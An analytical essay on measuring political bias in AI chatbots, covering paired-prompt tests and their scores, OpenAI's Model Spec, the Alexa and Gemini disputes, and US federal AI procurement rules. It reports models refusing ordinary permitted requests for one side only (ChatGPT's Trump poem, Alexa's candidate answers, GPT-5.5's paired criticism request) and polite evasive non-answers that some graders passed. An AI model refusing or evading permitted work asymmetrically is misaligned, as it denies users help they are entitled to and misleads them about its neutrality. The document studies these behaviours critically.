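Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts covering nine kinds of task and 150 topics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair on whether the two replies are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low mark. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Anthropic separately reports refusals and how often replies acknowledge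 opposing views.

ChatGPT's Biden poem and its refusal to write one about Trump would together fail a paired test of equal treatment, and would count as one refusal in two replies. The refusal rate matters because a model can treat both sides equally by refusing both.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Because Anthropic had used Claude to grade a test that included its own models, it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The set-up is harder to defend than the grading, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that told them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

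The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Reuter and Schulze had counted such evasions as refusals, so the choice of grader can determine whether a polite non-answer is reflected in the score.

OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 marked each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing a political question without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for the older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The GPT-5 models scored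 about 30% lower than their predecessors. Unjustified refusals were rare. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

This grader is given one reply at a time, so it could mark down a refusal to praise Trump but could not compare that refusal with the poem about Biden. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of political bias, but that figure covers all replies, including those about recipes and code, not just replies to political requests.

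### Scores for 2026 models

In May 2026, Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley ran Anthropic's pairs on newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They also built a stricter test with 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and Bernie Sanders with Trump. They asked each model to present each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, in five wordings. One wording begins "Write a paragraph describing how good", which is close to the request for an admiring poem.

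GPT-5.5 graded the replies to the stricter test for sentiment consistency and helpfulness. It judged consistency by comparing the two replies in each pair for slanted framing, such as caveats attached to only one side. It scored each reply separately for helpfulness.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's pairs) | Refusals (Anthropic's measure) | Sentiment consistency (stricter test) | Helpfulness (stricter test) |
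|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Refusals now account for only part of the unevenness. If Grok 4.3 refused 10% of requests, the refusals could spoil at most 20% of the pairs, even with each in a different pair. But 47% failed, so most of the difference must lie in the quality of the answers. The score does not show which side Grok favoured. It may not have been the left, because Phan and colleagues placed Grok to the right of the other AI models in a separate exercise on policy preferences.

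Scores from different runs are hard to compare. Anthropic had given Grok 4 a score of 96% six months earlier, but the version and the grader had both changed. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 95%, five points higher than Phan and colleagues found.

The stricter test produced at least one pair of responses that closely resembles the poems. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. It refused a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticise particular doctrines and practices instead. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it is no better evidence of how often models treat such requests differently than a screenshot from 2023. The sentiment scores are better evidence of that, and they are low for every model in the table.

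These results also call for some caution. Phan and colleagues call their second measure "helpfulness consistency", but it averages the scores of single replies. A model that fully helped one side and gave the other nothing would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both. The ranking also depends on which model is the judge. Among the six commercial models that the researchers regraded, GPT-5.5 had the highest combined score when it judged the replies itself, but came fourth with each of the three other judges.

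Scores have not risen steadily from older models to newer ones. Sentiment consistency in OpenAI's models rose from 28.1% for GPT-4 to 42.6% for GPT-5, then fell to 38.0% for GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, did better than any of them at 48.6%, but scored only 24.4% for helpfulness. Adding Anthropic's system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised sentiment consistency by about 12 points but lowered helpfulness by the same amount.

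Training can make a model more even-handed and less likely to refuse. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. They rewarded both balanced language and helpfulness, because rewarding only balance would have taught the model to hedge everything, and rewarding only helpfulness would have taught it to adopt whatever slant the user wanted. Its even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. This took so little training that large developers could probably reduce the remaining unevenness if they made it a priority.

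Anthropic reports that, among its newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing political views, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 perform much like earlier models on bias.

Tests outside American politics suggest that one-sided refusals persist in some models but not most. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which pairs countries in international conflicts, two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of a question for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model exceeded 2.8%. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models convey the positions of German parties. In the baseline condition, scores for the parties ranged only from 94% to 99%. When information was missing, the gaps widened, and Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below the scores for the others.

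Human readers may be more likely than AI graders to see bias in a model's answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how models discussed contentious topics.

### When the two subjects differ

Every paired test assumes that both halves deserve the same treatment, which is doubtful for some pairs. The list that Phan and colleagues used pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, which are not opposites, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. If the evidence on a question favours one side, an accurate model will treat the two sides unequally. Phan and colleagues cite a study by Suyash Fulay and others, which found that training models to be truthful also moved them to the left. They take this as a reason to correct models afterwards,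 but it could also mean that part of the lean comes from accuracy. Potter and colleagues ask whether neutrality is the right aim.

Phan and colleagues reply that their training targets only the gap between left and right on contested questions and leaves consensus positions alone. Their list of manipulative techniques includes presenting a fringe view as equal to a consensus one. Their reply is reasonable where a consensus exists, but someone still has to decide which questions are contested. They used an AI model to do this, based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.

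The objection is stronger for requests for evidence than for requests for poems. A request for evidence that the war on drugs was good might warrant a less substantial answer than the matching request about decriminalisation, depending on what the research shows. The poems about Biden and Trump needed no such evidence and could have praised different qualities in each man.

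## What companies and governments did with the complaint

Fortune (2023) reported that Musk tweeted "What we need is TruthGPT" on 17 February 2023, the day after OpenAI published part of its reviewer guidelines, and that he was planning a rival to ChatGPT by the end of the month. He founded xAI later that year, and the company released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

There is no sign that the poems moved Musk to start a company, though these events followed them closely. He was already warning about "woke" AI in mid-December, some six weeks before the poems circulated, so they gave him another example of a problem he already believed in. He also had other grievances against OpenAI, which he had invested in early and whose board he had left in 2018. In an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, he complained that OpenAI had allied itself closely with Microsoft and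 was no longer a nonprofit, according to Fortune (2023).

Musk has argued that AI models take on the philosophy of the communities that develop them. If so, the same applies to xAI. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* notes that xAI has also struggled with claims of bias. Phan and colleagues, for example, placed Grok to the right of other AI models.

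### What OpenAI's rules now require

Altman promised in February 2023 to let users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour. By July 2025, when OpenAI published *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), users could change the chatbot's tone and give it instructions. OpenAI wrote that these controls "don't change the facts". It also committed to objectivity by default and described feedback sessions with civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

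The rules that bear most directly on the poems are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, told the model not to try to change anyone's mind, which does not settle whether it should praise a politician on request. OpenAI issued a revised version in February 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed its rules, among them "No topic is off limits" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), contains both, along with examples of how the model should respond:

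- If a user asks for a persuasive speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice in an election, the model should write it. OpenAI allows political content for a broad audience whichever politician it concerns, but not messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups.
- If a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should provide one, and may mention the millions of deaths. OpenAI classes a refusal as a violation.
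- If a user submits the same mathematical proof under the names Mike and Maria, the model should give both the same mark.

Under these rules ChatGPT should write both poems. A poem praising Trump is no more partisan than a speech for Candidate X, and a model that will argue for Stalin has no good reason to refuse to do the same for an American president. OpenAI also tells the model never to avoid a topic "solely because it is sensitive or controversial", which rules out the reason ChatGPT gave AllSides for refusing. The 2023 reviewer guidelines had supported either writing the poem or refusing.

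OpenAI wants the model to "generally" fulfil such requests, and companies that build products on its models can override the rule. These examples also do not require the two poems to be equally warm. The paired prompt about Mike and Maria illustrates a fairness rule about demographic details and protected traits, which would not obviously include a politician's party.

OpenAI has since updated the Spec at least twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenage users, false premises and several smaller matters, but none to the political rules, so those rules probably still apply.

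In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models adhered to the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had in May 2024, and attributed most of the gain to better alignment rather than to the new rules. In October 2025 it still acknowledged in the Spec that its production models did not fully reflect it. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that important context can be separated from controversy. Someone still has to decide what context a model should add to a poem about Trump or Biden.

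The Spec has a documented connection with the complaints of early 2023, because OpenAI had promised clearer instructions on controversial figures and the Spec contains them. But the poems were only one of those complaints, and the Candidate X example names no real politician. The origin of another example is more recognisable. OpenAI instructs the model to answer "Yes" when a user asks whether misgendering one person would be acceptable to stop a nuclear war. That question closely resembles the one about a slur and a nuclear bomb that spread on Twitter in the same week as the poems.

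While the rules became more specific, OpenAI became more careful about what it promised. The Express Tribune reported that the company had removed a reference to a "politically unbiased" model from a policy document. OpenAI still described any biases as "bugs, not features", a phrase it had used in February 2023.

### Gemini's images and Alexa's answers

In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of historical figures and got people of the wrong race or sex. Google suspended Gemini's images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. Google had therefore adjusted its model deliberately, as critics accused OpenAI of doing, but had not intended this result.

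Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, came much closer to repeating the poem episode. In a video that spread on 3 September 2024, Alexa gave reasons to vote for Vice President Kamala Harris but not for Trump. Fox Business reporters asked Alexa both questions themselves for *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*. When they asked about Trump, Alexa said it would not promote "a specific political party or a specific candidate". When they asked about Harris directly afterwards, it said there were "many reasons to vote for Kamala Harris".

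Jim Jordan, the Republican at the centre of the later praise-poem dispute in Congress, wrote to Amazon's chief executive as chair of the House Judiciary Committee. Amazon answered that it had promptly fixed an error, according to Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship*. Senator Lindsey Graham also wrote to Amazon, in a letter quoted on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, citing a "widespread belief among conservatives" that companies like Amazon favoured liberal causes.

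Amazon gave a fuller explanation in a briefing to the House committee's staff, which one unnamed source described for Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. Amazon employees had written manual overrides (fixed replies to certain questions) for Trump and Biden but not for Harris, because few users were asking about her. Between 21 July, when she entered the race, and 2 September, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. Amazon added the Harris override within two hours of the video appearing and later wrote overrides for all candidates.

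This explanation fits the timing, since Harris had been a candidate for only six weeks. It also implies that Alexa would have refused to promote Biden, which a recording from before July could confirm. However, it may not cover every reply, because a single fixed reply would not produce the variety that Fox Business found. In another answer it printed, Alexa said it could not provide information on US government policies, and some responses varied with the model of speaker.

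If Amazon's account is right, its employees had hard coded Alexa's refusal, but the asymmetry was an oversight. They could find the gap in a list and close it the same day. Alexander Zubatov suspected that OpenAI's employees had hard coded ChatGPT's refusal too. OpenAI, by its own account, had no rule about Trump to correct and could not explain the refusal. Amazon stopped Alexa from promoting any candidate, while OpenAI's later rules call for both poems.

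The Gemini and Alexa disputes began with new images and a new video, so they resemble the poem episode but don't depend on it. Greg Lukianoff's testimony about the Jim Jordan poem is better evidence of the episode's influence, because it reused the poem test.

### The 2025 executive order

Trump signed an executive order on federal purchases of AI on 23 July 2025, six months into his second term. Under The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models that satisfy two "Unbiased AI Principles":

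- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer requests for factual information truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

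Trump's three examples of what had gone wrong did not include the poems. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in its images, which matches the Gemini dispute. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In the third example, a model's answer was that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the second example involves the same request made about different groups, as the poems did, and it compares races rather than parties or politicians.

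The order is weak evidence that the poems shaped policy. The poems helped popularise the "woke AI" label in its title, but the Gemini images renewed the label's use a year later. The order's term "truth-seeking" resembles the name of Musk's TruthGPT, but the shared word does not show that Trump's staff took the idea from Musk.

The ChatGPT of February 2023 also probably would not have violated the order. The truth-seeking requirement hardly applies, because the user asked for a poem, not facts. The ban on encoding partisan judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, and nobody established that OpenAI intended the Trump refusal. To find a violation, an agency would have had to rely on the broader requirement that models be neutral and nonpartisan. The Biden poem alone would have been acceptable, since the user had asked for praise.

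Trump argued for the order by saying that Americans will depend on AI to learn and find information, so the government should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. He wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. The order's focus on government purchases is the strongest point in its favour, because any customer may set conditions for what it buys.

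Critics saw little protection in the distinction between buying AI and regulating it. The government is the technology industry's biggest customer, so companies would have to weigh content decisions against the administration's "whims", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) put it. A developer that sells similar models to the public might change those too. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) warned that the order encouraged companies to censor their chatbots, and likened the approach to China's.

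The order softens the neutrality principle by letting vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A public document like the Model Spec could therefore help OpenAI comply.

### From the order to contract terms

Trump gave the White House budget office 120 days, until 20 November, to write guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, issued it three weeks late, on 11 December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) kept both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Vought told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Staff must also have a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

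Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for further information, including the results of bias tests. Vought gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method.

The kind of comparison that made the poems famous thus became an example in federal guidance. Vought does not mention the poems, though, and Anthropic had recently published a test built on paired prompts, so the example more likely came from current industry practice. The tests are part of the additional information that agencies can choose to request, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* made them sound compulsory by reporting that Vought was directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

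If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract and, under Trump's order, charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. His guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have been slow to put these principles into contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles in May, two months after Vought's deadline for updating policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for use across the government, was still revising its clause that summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments on a June draft. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the draft.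 A contractors' coalition argued that firms supplying other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", and companies complained that the term "unbiased AI principles" was vague.

The complaint about vagueness is well founded. Results can depend on the grader, as they did for Phan and colleagues, so two agencies could test the same product and reach different conclusions about its neutrality.

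GSA made concessions on the wording of its final clause, effective from 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly omits "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

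In other respects the government kept or gained power. It may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. GSA adopted the clause as an immediate departure from its existing regulations, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that a formal rulemaking must follow.

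The Pentagon kept the original principles. On 20 October, a day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's procurement policy director, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials templates for writing the principles into contracts. He reminded them that compliance was mandatory, though they could adapt the language to the risk of each purchase, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A developer could now face different terms for the same model. A model that refused to praise one president but not another could breach the neutrality principle in a Pentagon contract. GSA's bias tests might detect the same refusal, but its contractors have promised only reasonable efforts on factual questions, which do not include requests for poems.
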